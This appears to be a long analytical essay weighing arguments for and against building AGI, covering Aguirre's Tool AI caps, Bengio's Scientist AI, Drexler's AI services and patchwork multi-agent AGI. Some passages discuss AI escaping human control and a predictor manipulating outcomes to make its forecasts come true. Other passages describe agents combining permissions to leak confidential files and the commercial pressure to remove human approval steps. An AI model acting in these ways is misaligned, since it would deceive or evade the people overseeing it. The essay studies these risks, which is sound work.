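Goldfeder and colleagues also argue, without relying on the theorem, that a system with finite energy that tried to learn infinitely many tasks would have almost no energy for each. This is right if the tasks get equal shares and have nothing in common. But a system could use most of its energy on the tasks that matter most, and what it learns on one may help with others. The argument does rule out a machine that is good at literally everything, but few AGI developers are trying to build one.

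Goldfeder and colleagues also make a more modest claim, which the theorem does support, that an algorithm outperforms others by fitting its target problems. But the theorem doesn't limit how broad the target can be. The target could be protein structures, or it could be problems that arise in a world with stable physics and human languages. If the theorem were a problem for AGI, it would be a problem for SAI too, because it is about how algorithms search and learn.

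The choice between a broad and a narrow system depends on how much the tasks have in common. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when they share structure, but it can also cause negative transfer, where performance falls because the tasks must share a model's limited capacity. They expect that a system that predicts how proteins fold and also folds laundry would do worse on proteins than a specialist system, unless it developed specialised parts. That is a large exception, because some language models already send different inputs to different groups of internal parameters, and a company can still train and sell such a model as a single general product.

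### Hassabis and Musk's reply

The argument about human generality had already become public in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun dismissed the concept on a podcast and Hassabis replied on X that he was "just plain incorrect". Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, but accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. He also said that human brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, so they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, posted that Hassabis was right.

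Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people don't have unlimited time, memory or attention, so even if brains are roughly Turing machines, in practice they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. This is a good answer to the point about Turing machines, because a very simple computer could also compute anything computable with enough time and memory, and nobody would call it intelligent for that reason. But "all possible problems" again includes all the patternless ones that nobody needs to solve.

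Hassabis has a better argument about chess. He doesn't dispute that Carlsen plays imperfectly, but he finds it amazing that people could invent chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Goldfeder and colleagues say that people adapt well within the range of tasks they evolved to address. If that range includes designing airliners, it is very wide, and a machine with the same range would be general enough for most of what AGI developers want.

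The two sides disagreed less about how far AI had come. Fortune (2026) reported that Hassabis, speaking at Davos in January 2026, called the AI systems of the time "nowhere near" human-level AGI.

### Rejecting the goal but keeping general methods

Goldfeder and colleagues favour self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from unlabelled data, for example by predicting a missing part of it. This gives the model generic knowledge that it can adapt to many tasks, so developers don't have to train every specialist from scratch. They also favour world models, which simulate what will happen next so that a system can plan. They accept Sutton's bitter lesson and expect that, as computing power grows, developers will need to know less about proteins to build a protein-folding system, but they think the system will still do better if it concentrates on proteins. A developer could follow this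 advice and begin with broad training much as an AGI laboratory would.

Their real disagreement with some AGI developers is about architecture. They think the field relies too much on models that generate text one token at a time, because small errors accumulate. In a formula that LeCun has used in lectures, the chance that an answer of n tokens is entirely correct is

P = (1 − e)^n

where e is the chance of an error at each token. With an error rate of 1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be correct only about 0.004% of the time. But the formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one. GPT-6 Astra's success on long computer tasks is hard to reconcile with errors that build up in this way.

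According to The Decoder, LeCun has since argued that real intelligence appears when a system solves new problems without prior training. Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 are at least some evidence that a broadly trained model can deal with novelty. They don't quite meet LeCun's standard, because Astra had an enormous amount of training before it saw the games, though every adult also brings prior learning to a new problem.

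### Marcus's case for specialised tools

Gary Marcus has a more practical objection. In a 2025 *New York Times* essay, excerpted in his *Is AGI the right goal for AI?*, he argues that technology companies should focus less on "one-size-fits-all tools" and more on narrow tools for particular problems in fields such as science, medicine and education. He doesn't oppose AGI in principle and thinks it could change the world, but he thinks it may be the wrong near-term goal and that large language models are the wrong way to reach it. On the same day, he and more than 30 other researchers published a definition of AGI based on the abilities of a well-educated adult.

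Marcus's first premise is that language models are prone to hallucinations (confident false statements) and other errors. This has held up in part, since general-purpose models can still make basic errors in long projects. But they have also become useful for much harder work than his essay might suggest. If mathematicians confirm the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Claude helped to produce, a general-purpose model will have helped solve one of the hardest specialised problems.

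Marcus also cites a study from MIT's NANDA Initiative, which found that 95% of companies that ran AI pilots saw little or no return. These were early trials with models that are now out of date, so the figure is weak evidence of what the same companies could achieve today. The study also didn't compare general models with narrow tools, so it doesn't show that narrow tools would have done better. A general model that fails in a company's pilot might need more specialisation, or better data and staff who know how to use it.

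His third figure is a projected shortfall of $800 billion in AI companies' revenue by the end of 2030. Nobody can check this yet. Even if it proves accurate, it would mainly show that investors had paid too much. Many nineteenth-century railway companies went bankrupt, but the railways were still useful.

His examples of specialised AI that works very well come from Waymo, which makes self-driving cars, and Google DeepMind. But Google DeepMind is also trying to build AGI, so a company evidently doesn't have to give up that goal to make good specialised tools.

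### What AI researchers say they prefer

Critics of the AGI goal often cite a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. In it, 77% of respondents prioritized designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over directly pursuing AGI, while 23% put AGI first. Salvaggio takes this as a sign that most experts share his view that AGI distracts from better-defined goals.

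475 people responded to the AAAI (2025) survey. About 20% were students, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% worked in corporate research. Just over half were in North America. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions about, and only about 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose robots and other embodied AI. Well under 475 people may therefore have answered the question about AGI, and those with strong views on AGI were perhaps more likely to answer it.

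A bigger problem is that the two options don't exclude each other, since a researcher could want AGI and also want it to have an acceptable balance of risks and benefits. Hassabis could probably choose the first option without changing anything he does. Respondents would also find it hard to vote against acceptable risk. The 77% shows that few respondents wanted to pursue AGI regardless of the consequences, but not that most wanted to abandon it. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* reports that most respondents either opposed a proposal to halt AGI research until researchers could fully control such systems or thought that nobody could enforce the halt.

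The survey also found that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This could be a reason to work on something other than AGI, or equally a reason to look for a better route to it. The respondents answered well before GPT-6 Astra, and some may have changed their minds since.

AI researchers gave more varied answers to an open-ended question. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked 4,260 researchers in mid-2024 what one thing worried them most about AI, and sorted the answers into 51 categories. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, and only 3% named existential risk. Hype, which is central to Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' argument, was named by 5.1%. Each researcher could name only one worry and may well have had others.

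## The case for powerful tools without AGI

Some people accept that AGI is achievable, perhaps soon, but think nobody should build it yet because nobody could control it. In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025) calls for governments to stop developers short of AGI and steer them towards "Tool AI", which stays under human direction. Aguirre is a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. In an endorsement on the Keep the Future Human website, the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls creating AGI "suicidal" and says "we can get those enormous benefits without creating artificial general intelligence".

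### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre takes AGI to stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence. He counts a system as general only if it can handle some tasks its developers never trained it for, and as intelligent if it matches human experts at what it does best. People have all three properties, so a machine that also had them could replace people outright. Aguirre's "full" AGI does essentially all cognitive work at least as well as top experts. That is a much higher standard than Google DeepMind's Competent level, which is set at the median skilled adult.

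Aguirre expects people to lose control of such a system because it would be too fast and too complex to follow. He asks readers to imagine running a company in which everyone else works 100 times faster, so each employee does two and a half weeks of work while the chief executive spends an hour on a report. For superintelligence, he compares the person in charge to a fern trying to control General Motors. These comparisons are less convincing if the system's goals match its owners', since fast and loyal staff might still run the company well. But Aguirre expects serious trouble even then, because obedient AGI would concentrate power in a few companies or governments, and rival states might fight to stop it.

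He thinks that people can probably manage systems with only one or two of the properties. AlphaFold is highly intelligent but neither general nor autonomous. He rates GPT-4, OpenAI's main model from 2023, as strong in generality but weak in intelligence and autonomy. A driverless car is highly autonomous but can only drive, although one that drove as well as an expert would arguably be highly intelligent too.

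Tool AI can be general. Aguirre would allow a very capable general system that only answers questions, or a general assistant at roughly human level. Marcus, by contrast, wants companies to concentrate on tools for particular fields.

GPT-6 Astra probably falls short of full AGI in Aguirre's sense, but it seems to be strong in all three of generality, intelligence and autonomy. It is at least as general as GPT-4, and Aguirre already counted OpenAI's older model o3 as strong in intelligence. Astra can also work through long computer tasks largely on its own. If it is strong in all three, developers have already built the kind of system he wanted them to avoid.

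### Limits on computation, liability and oversight

Aguirre starts with computing power because regulators can count it. He proposes a cap of 10^27 FLOP (single additions or multiplications) on the total computation behind any model's output, about 50 times the estimated computation used to train GPT-4. The total includes preparing the data and, for a small model trained on a larger one's outputs, the larger model's total. Otherwise a developer could train a huge model in secret and release only a small copy.

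By Aguirre's figures, 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips perform roughly 10^18 FLOP per second, so a cluster of 100,000 would perform 10^20 and reach the cap in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. OpenAI used an even larger cluster for Astra. Chips rarely run at full speed, but newer ones are faster than the H100, so Astra may be close to the cap or past it.

Aguirre would also limit how fast a system can run, to 10^20 FLOP per second. This cap could restrict some models much more than others. GPT-4 needed roughly 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second to handle text at human speed, so a system like it could run at least 10,000 times faster than a person. But Aguirre estimates that o3 needed about 10^20 to solve abstract puzzles as quickly as people do, which would put it right at the limit.

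Only a handful of companies make advanced AI chips, and Aguirre wants them to build the controls into the hardware. A chip could block connections to unapproved chips, or stop working unless a regulator renewed its licence. Regulators could also check a chip's location by timing its reply to a message. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be less than 150 kilometres away.

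His liability rules apply to systems that are strong in all three properties. Developers would face strict liability, which means they would pay for harm even if nobody could show they were careless. The companies involved would share responsibility and have to divide the payments among themselves. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. A developer could return to ordinary fault-based rules by showing that its system is small, weak, narrow, passive or controllable.

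Legislators could introduce these rules fairly quickly, since courts already apply strict liability to explosives and other dangerous goods. But no company could pay for a catastrophe that cost more than it owned, and Aguirre agrees that liability is not the right way to prevent large-scale harm. He therefore adds tiers of regulation, most of which require a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough.

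| Tier | System | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | No requirement | No requirement |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | No requirement | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Government approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees a limit on risk, plus safeguards such as a permanent off switch |
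| RT-4 | Above either computing cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

AlphaFold and GPT-4 would both be in RT-1. Astra would probably be in RT-3, or in RT-4 if its training exceeded the cap.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, has proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. One part would generate hypotheses, and a neutral part would estimate how likely they are. He and 12 colleagues described it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), and he launched a nonprofit in Montreal, LawZero, to develop it.

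LawZero plans two changes to training. Language models learn by imitating text, and the people who wrote it had goals and biases. LawZero would mark the difference between "someone claimed X" and "X is true", so that the system learns to explain why people make claims instead of repeating the claims. It would also never reward the system for what happens after people hear its predictions. A system rewarded whenever a forecast came true could predict a bank run and frighten customers into withdrawing their money, which would make the forecast come true. LawZero calls removing this incentive "consequence invariance".

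Bengio's team set out a mathematical case for the design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), they argue that a predictor could cause serious harm only by being dishonest in a coordinated way across many separate answers, and that training would penalise this. A common penalty for forecasts shows how. A forecaster who gave probability p to what actually happened pays −ln p. If the true chance of an accident is 20%, an honest forecast costs, on average,

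−0.2 ln 0.2 − 0.8 ln 0.8 ≈ 0.50

while a forecaster who hides the danger by reporting 1% pays about 0.93.

The penalty works best for questions that trainers can check. It is harder to establish whether honesty carries over to questions that nobody can check, and the proof depends on assumptions that Bengio's team still wants to test. The team also excludes deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes and larger agents built on top of the predictor.

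LawZero has produced papers and raised money, but its research page lists no released model. In experiments reported in one of its papers, existing language models could detect when researchers had interfered with their internal activity. In September 2026, Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to 300 million Canadian dollars, including money for computing infrastructure and an office in Berlin (LawZero, 2026). Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, from November 2026, still describes LawZero's system as under development.

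Bengio wants Scientist AI to monitor other companies' agents. In TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, he says it must be at least as smart as the agents it monitors, so a small prototype wouldn't settle whether the idea works. He hopes to demonstrate the method first and then persuade governments, donors or AI companies to pay for training on the scale of the leading models. Training at that scale might exceed Aguirre's computing cap.

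### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025, Aguirre's Future of Life Institute launched a public campaign with a narrower demand. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until the public strongly supports that development and there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". A note above the statement describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Someone could sign the statement and still support building an AGI only as good as an ordinary professional.

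More than 800 public figures had signed by the launch on October 22, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). They included Bengio, Hinton and Russell, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, conservative media figure Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. By late July 2026 there were 71,390 signatures. The list shows that people across the political spectrum worry about superintelligence, but it is weaker evidence that superintelligence would be uncontrollable, because many of the famous signatories have no expertise in AI.

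The institute published a US poll alongside the statement. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, surveyed 2,000 adults between September 29 and October 5, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI", which significantly exceeds the best human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks, and said how its development should proceed. Thirty percent said it should never happen, and about 34% would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. The institute added these two groups together to get the 64% in its publicity. Another 16% wanted development to go ahead through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

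Max Tegmark, the institute's president, went further in Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, claiming that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted the 5% who chose "as quickly as possible" from 100%, but the remaining 95% includes people who were happy with normal business processes and people who weren't sure. The description may also have made respondents more cautious, because it included many researchers' view that AI could go from expert-level to superhuman within months or even weeks, although it also mentioned "enormous benefits".

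The answers about "expert-level AI" are more relevant to AGI. Bryson Gillette described this as an autonomous system that performs as well as skilled professionals across a wide range of tasks. In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 40% wanted to wait for proof that it is safe and controllable, and only 17% thought nobody should ever develop it. Together, they make a majority that roughly agreed with Aguirre that it should wait.

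### Why tools tend to become agents

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents will outcompete tools. He expects agents to be worth more to their users and to become more intelligent.

The economic part of his argument is that people are slow. Suppose a job has 100 steps, an AI needs two seconds for each, and a person takes a minute to approve each one. The AI alone finishes in 200 seconds, but with approval the job takes 6,200 seconds, or 31 times as long. If the AI becomes twice as fast, approval makes the job take 61 times as long. So the better AI gets, the more a company gains by removing the person.

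Branwen also argues that an agent can learn from less data than a pure predictor, because it can choose what to find out next instead of relying on whatever data people give it. Suppose researchers want the lowest effective dose of a drug out of 1,024 possible doses, and every higher dose also works. An agent can test the middle dose, rule out half the range and repeat, which takes ten tests. A system given results only for randomly chosen doses would usually need hundreds. Branwen applies the same idea to a system's own thinking. An agent can learn how long to work on a problem, when to look something up and which tool to use.

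Developers could avoid much of the economic cost by having their tools ask for approval less often. If a person checks only the five most important steps, the job takes 500 seconds, or 2.5 times as long as the AI would take alone. Checking can also be worth the wait when systems make mistakes. Aguirre points out that a system that gets each step right 97% of the time will complete a 20-step task only about half the time. But as systems become more reliable, checks will catch fewer errors and look like a waste of money.

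Developers can also separate choosing an experiment from pursuing a result. A predictor could rank experiments by how informative they would be, and a person could run the best one. LawZero plans a similar system, in which separate code that people can audit carries out searches and uses tools, and a guardrail blocks risky answers. This might preserve much of the advantage in learning. But a predictor connected to code that acts on its predictions looks a lot like an agent, and LawZero's proof covers only the predictor. LawZero is also researching agentic versions. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio presents non-agentic AI as a possible first step towards safe agents.

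Bengio largely accepts the economic argument. He told Fortune (2026) that the pressure to automate work and cut costs is "irresistible". If he and Branwen are right, companies won't voluntarily limit themselves to tools for long, which is why Aguirre relies on law. Strict liability could make an agent less profitable than a tool even if the agent worked much faster, but only if courts and regulators can distinguish agents from tools.

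### Can anyone enforce the boundary?

Developers can make a model autonomous after they have trained it. A general model that answers questions becomes a simple agent once someone writes a program that gives it a goal, lets it use a browser and keeps prompting it for the next step. The AutoGPT project did this with GPT-4. The resulting agent often got stuck, so Aguirre's rating of GPT-4 as weak in autonomy is reasonable. But the same program might work well with a stronger model.

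Aguirre anticipates this. He counts a system as strongly autonomous if someone could easily make it perform long tasks, and as passive only if it would stay limited "even under modest modification". This closes the loophole but may permit very few systems. He concedes in a note that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily turn into an agent. He suggests training systems that plan badly, or "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. Either would make the tool less useful. Such an oracle, for example, would avoid a doctor's question about which treatment to give.

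So the most attractive tool in Aguirre's scheme, a brilliant general system that only answers questions, might fail his own test. A regulator would have to test each model with the best available software around it, and retest it whenever that software improved. Keeping a model on the developer's servers helps, because the developer can restrict what customers do with it. Once anyone can download the model, Aguirre wants regulators to assume that people will remove whatever safeguards they can. He would also let people combine limited systems into a very general and capable one, as long as they could monitor and understand it. This raises the question of whether enough tools could add up to AGI.

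The computing caps don't depend on a definition of autonomy, but they become weaker as algorithms improve. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell 2.5-fold each year. If the most capable models followed the same trend, a capability that took 10^27 FLOP in 2025 would take about 10^25 five years later, because 2.5^5 is about 98. Regulators would have to lower the cap about a hundredfold to compensate. They would also need China to agree, and Aguirre suggests that the United States could lift its pause if other countries refused to take similar steps. The caps could therefore delay AGI for a while, which is roughly what he claims, but not for decades.

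### What would the delay cost?

Aguirre thinks people would lose "surprisingly little" by stopping short of AGI. Systems like AlphaFold use far less computation than his caps allow, and scientists could keep improving them. Only the benefits that need AI to work unsupervised across many fields would have to wait. These include much of the broad automation that Erdil and Barnett expect to be AI's most valuable use. Aguirre sees the wholesale replacement of workers mainly as a danger, so he wouldn't count all of the delayed automation as a loss.

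New medicines are a harder problem for him. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay, he accepts that curing all diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost", but he doesn't estimate how long. Hassabis's guess is that AGI might have taken ten years longer in something like CERN, but we can infer little from that about any particular medicine.

How much longer patients would wait for a new drug without AGI depends heavily on whether AGI could shorten clinical trials as well as discovery. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test in people, and that AI tools cut discovery to two years while AGI cuts it to one. Without AGI, patients would wait one extra year. If AGI could also cut testing to four years, they would wait five extra years. Some cures might also be impossible to find with tools alone, and patients would then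 have to wait until somebody built AGI.

Aguirre replies that people can always build AGI later, once they know how to do it safely, and that almost everyone would still benefit. The exceptions are those who die in the meantime. Suppose that AGI would prevent 30 million deaths a year in a world of 8 billion people. A ten-year delay would then mean 300 million deaths that AGI would have prevented. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worth it if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 300 million / 8 billion, or 3.75 percentage points. So a person could support the delay without thinking that extinction is likely. But they would have to believe that researchers would use the ten years to learn how to control AGI, because otherwise the risk would stay about the same.

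## The case that the goal makes little difference

Hassabis, LeCun and Aguirre disagree about which goal AI developers should choose, but they all assume that the choice matters. Two arguments suggest that it might not. The spillover argument is that developers will produce useful technologies along the way whatever their final goal is, so it hardly matters whether anyone reaches AGI. Under the convergence argument, aiming at general capability makes little difference because narrow work will eventually produce it anyway.

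People often combine these arguments, even though the spillover argument is strongest if AGI never arrives and the convergence argument is a reason to think it will. Someone who relies on both has to believe that AGI is hard to avoid but wouldn't change very much.

### What the spillover argument needs

Suppose that a research programme produces intermediate technologies worth T, has a probability p of reaching AGI, and costs C. If AGI has a net value of E, counting its harms as well as its benefits, the programme's expected value is

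V = T + pE − C

The difference between an AGI programme (A) and a narrow programme (N) is then

V_A − V_N = (T_A − T_N) + (p_A − p_N)E − (C_A − C_N)

The narrow programme may have some chance of reaching AGI too, since researchers sometimes find things they weren't looking for.

For the goal to make little difference, the intermediate technologies must be worth nearly the same under both goals, the endpoints must have similar expected value, and the costs must be similar, unless the differences cancel out. It isn't enough for the intermediate technologies to be valuable.

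The numbers below are invented.

| | AGI programme | Narrow programme |
|---|---|---|
| Value of intermediate technologies | 100 | 101 |
| Probability of reaching AGI | 10% | 2% |
| Cost | 60 | 60 |
| Expected value if AGI is worth 20 | 42 | 41.4 |
| Expected value if AGI is worth 1,000 | 140 | 61 |
| Expected value if AGI is worth −1,000 | −60 | 21 |

If AGI is worth 20, the programmes differ in value by only 0.6, so a funder has little reason to prefer either. If AGI is worth 1,000 and nothing else changes, the AGI programme is worth more than twice as much as the narrow one. If AGI is worth −1,000 because of the harm it would do, the AGI programme is worse than doing nothing, while the narrow programme is still worth funding.

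So the spillover argument can persuade people who think that AGI is very unlikely, or that it would add little to the tools developers build on the way. It can't persuade Altman, who wants to build AGI, or Aguirre, who wants to prevent it, because both think the stakes are enormous. If the value of AGI is 1,000 or -1,000, each extra percentage point of probability changes the expected value by 10.

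### Where AlphaFold and the transformer came from

The argument also holds only if the intermediate technologies are about equally valuable under both goals. Supporters of the AGI goal can point to AlphaFold. DeepMind had aimed at AGI from the start, and it drew on its earlier work on Go to develop AlphaFold.

But the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, came from work on machine translation. Most earlier translation systems processed a sentence one word at a time. The transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, compares all the words in a sentence with one another at once, using a mechanism called attention. This suited chips that do many calculations in parallel, so training was much faster. OpenAI then built its GPT models on the transformer, and DeepMind used attention in the version of AlphaFold that solved the protein structure prediction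 problem in 2020. Research on translation therefore contributed to both a leading specialised system and the leading general ones.

This is good evidence that important technologies can come from people who aren't aiming at AGI, and that ideas move easily between projects. It is much weaker evidence that the two goals produce equally valuable technologies overall, because we can learn little about the average project from two famous successes, and nobody knows what DeepMind's staff would have built under a different mission.

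It is also unclear whether the company's goal or the team's should count. DeepMind was aiming at AGI, but its AlphaFold team was trying to predict protein structures, which is as narrow a goal as translation. The company's goal may still have mattered if it affected which projects DeepMind chose or who wanted to work there.

### What the space race gave back

Politicians often cite the race to the Moon as proof that an ambitious goal produces enough new technology to justify its cost. In *Moonshot*, the economists Kantor and Whalley (2025) tested this by estimating how the spending affected American manufacturing. The spending was large enough to have an effect. NASA's annual budget rose from about $7 billion in 1961 to about $51 billion in 1966, in 2021 dollars, and the programme employed over 400,000 people at its peak, according to an earlier draft of the paper (Kantor and Whalley 2023).

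The main difficulty is that NASA hired firms that were already good at the relevant work and might have grown anyway. Kantor and Whalley therefore needed to know which industries had a head start before the space race began. They took a list of space technologies from declassified CIA reports on the Soviet programme, because NASA's own choices would have reflected what American firms could already supply. They then searched US patents from before 1958 to see which industries in which counties had specialised in those technologies, and compared these industries with others over the period 1947 to 1992. The two groups had followed similar trends before the space race, which makes it more likely that the later differences came from NASA's spending.

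The space industries grew by about 35 to 50% relative to the others. But Kantor and Whalley found little sign that other industries in the same county, or neighbouring counties, benefited. Firms hired more workers and produced more but didn't become much more productive. The effects weren't much larger by the early 1990s, so the benefits don't seem to have just been delayed. In *Technological spillovers* (2025), an American Economic Association interview with both economists, Kantor suggests that this is because the programme mostly combined and sped up existing ideas rather than advancing basic knowledge.

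They estimate that the space race had a fiscal multiplier of about 0.3, meaning that each extra dollar of government spending added about 30 cents to output. The usual figure for government spending in general is 0.6 to 0.8, according to Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works. On these figures, $10 billion spent on the space race added about $3 billion to output, but its opportunity cost was the $6 billion to $8 billion that the same money would have added elsewhere. The $3 billion was a real benefit, but the space programme was still a poor way to raise output.

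An AGI programme should be compared with what its money, chips and researchers would have produced elsewhere, so a list of useful spin-offs can't show on its own that the programme was worthwhile.

The multiplier is uncertain. The 2023 draft put it at 1.6, more than five times the later figure. Even with that higher estimate, Kantor and Whalley concluded that the space race had raised output about as much as ordinary government spending, so neither version supports the claim that the space race was unusually productive. They also warned that they had probably underestimated the technological spillovers, because they left out universities, NASA's own research centres, other countries and everything outside manufacturing. An invention that helped every county equally would also be hard to detect by comparing counties.

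AI research probably has larger spillovers than the space race did. A Moon rocket has few other uses, while a language model that can write code and summarise documents is useful in most industries. Whalley advises judging a mission by the value of completing it. For AGI this means estimating E, which people who appeal to spillovers hope to avoid.

### Drexler's AI services

The convergence argument doesn't depend on AGI being worth little. If the narrow programme in the example also had a 10% chance of reaching AGI, the two programmes would differ in expected value by only 1, whatever AGI was worth.

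*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes in detail how this might happen, using a model called Comprehensive AI Services. Each service performs a limited task with limited time and resources. A translation service, for example, might contain a great deal of knowledge about history and chemistry but use it only to translate.

Drexler expects AI to automate more and more human tasks. Developing AI is one of them, so AI should gradually automate that too, and eventually some services will build new ones. Suppose a hospital needs a system for a job no existing service can do. Development services could interpret the request, ask the hospital to clarify it, propose designs, build and test one, and improve it after release. The collection of services could then grow to cover any task, even if no single system in it could do everything. Drexler says that the "C" in his "CAIS", which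 stands for "comprehensive", is effectively the "G" for "general" in AGI.

Unlike a fixed bundle of narrow systems, such a collection might pass Legg's proposed test for AGI, because it could build a new service for any task the testers chose. But it would have to build the service quickly to be useful in an emergency.

Drexler concludes that an AGI agent (a single system that pursues goals and improves itself) would offer "no compelling value", since services could do everything it could. He also thinks services would be easier to control, because developers could test each component separately and have independent systems check one another's work.

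But he doesn't think services would make AGI agents impossible or even unlikely. He sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and points out that advanced development services would make agents easier to build. Because so many people want AGI, he expects somebody to build it unless others actively prevent them.

### Would a single agent replace the services?

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2019) thought it plausible that AI services would replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. But he doubted this would last. He thought powerful services would be hard to make safe, and weak ones would be hard to combine into something that could compete with a unified agent.

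One reason is that many tasks are hard to divide among separate services. Ngo gives the example of writing his own essay, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. It is hard to see how one service could do the understanding and another the writing. Many tasks also use the same abilities, so it may be cheaper to build them into one system. And a system that combines services for any new task would need a broad understanding of the world. If it also pursued goals of its own, it could use the other services to achieve them.

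Ngo expected businesses to push in this direction too. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategic advice, or on another AI's execution of it, a company has little reason to keep the executive. The company's AI services might then merge into one system with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, raised a similar objection in his summary of *Reframing Superintelligence*. In image recognition and language processing, systems that learned a whole task from data had overtaken systems made of separately designed parts. Shah therefore expected a unified agent to outperform services at most tasks once someone could build one, although he expected services to come first because they need less computing power. Drexler hoped that people would have time to use advanced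 services to prepare defences against dangerous agents. In the comments on Shah's summary, Wei Dai asked why someone wouldn't assemble an AGI from the services as soon as possible, which would leave no time to prepare.

Drexler wrote before general language models became useful products. He expected developers to build broad systems by combining more specialised ones, but they have mostly started with one broad model and adapted it to particular jobs, which is closer to what Ngo and Shah expected. Drexler was right, though, that companies would offer AI largely as services and use it to help develop more AI.

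This history fits poorly with the literal version of the convergence argument. The transformer came from narrow research, but developers got general models by training on a huge range of text, not by connecting narrow systems such as chess programs and protein predictors. Some of the most important of those developers were aiming at AGI. The argument is more convincing if it is about commercial goals. A company that only wants to sell the best coding assistant has good reasons to train a general-purpose model, because a programmer's instructions can refer to almost anything, and it could end up close to AGI without aiming at it.

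### Patchwork AGI

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) applies a similar idea to AI agents. It suggests that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork", a network of agents that together can do every task people routinely do, although no single agent can do them all.

They illustrate this with a financial report. One agent coordinates the work and has another find market news and company filings. A third extracts the revenue and profit figures, and a fourth writes and runs code to analyse the trends. The first agent then combines the results into a report that none of them could have produced alone.

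Companies may prefer this arrangement because the most capable models are too expensive for routine work. Suppose a job has 1,000 steps, and each step costs $1 with a top model or 5 cents with a specialised one. If only 50 steps need the top model, dividing the work costs $97.50 instead of $1,000. Such savings would give developers a reason to build many specialists, along with software that sends each step to the right one. Shared communication standards make it easier for agents from different companies to work together.

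A patchwork AGI might therefore emerge without anyone deciding to build it. Tomašev and colleagues think this could happen gradually, as agents acquire more skills, or suddenly, when someone introduces better software for coordinating existing agents. There might be no launch or obvious moment of arrival. They suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems no member could solve alone, across a wide enough range of cognitive tasks.

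It would also be harder to check for safety. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes a gap between verifying each agent and assuring the safety of the whole system. For example, one agent might have permission to read confidential files and another to send emails. Each could pass its own tests, but together they could leak the files.

The hypothesis is speculative. The financial report is a fairly modest task, and a model like GPT-6 Astra may need little help with it. As individual models improve, developers will have less need to combine agents to reach general ability, although they may still do it to save money. Tomašev and colleagues note that the agents could be copies of a single base model. The patchwork would then depend on someone having first trained a general-purpose model, so it wouldn't show that narrow work alone leads to AGI.

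### "AGI is not a milestone"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a different reason for thinking that AGI matters less than its developers suppose. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they argue that no level of capability will produce sudden effects on the world. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which had obviously succeeded and changed world politics almost immediately. They expect neither to be true of AGI.

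Narayanan and Kapoor's main reason is that a technology affects the economy only as people adopt it. Companies have to develop useful products, train their staff and reorganise their work, and governments have to settle legal questions. This took decades with electricity, computers and the internet. For similar reasons, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Knowledge of how to build AI models spreads quickly between countries, so they think which country uses the models better matters more.

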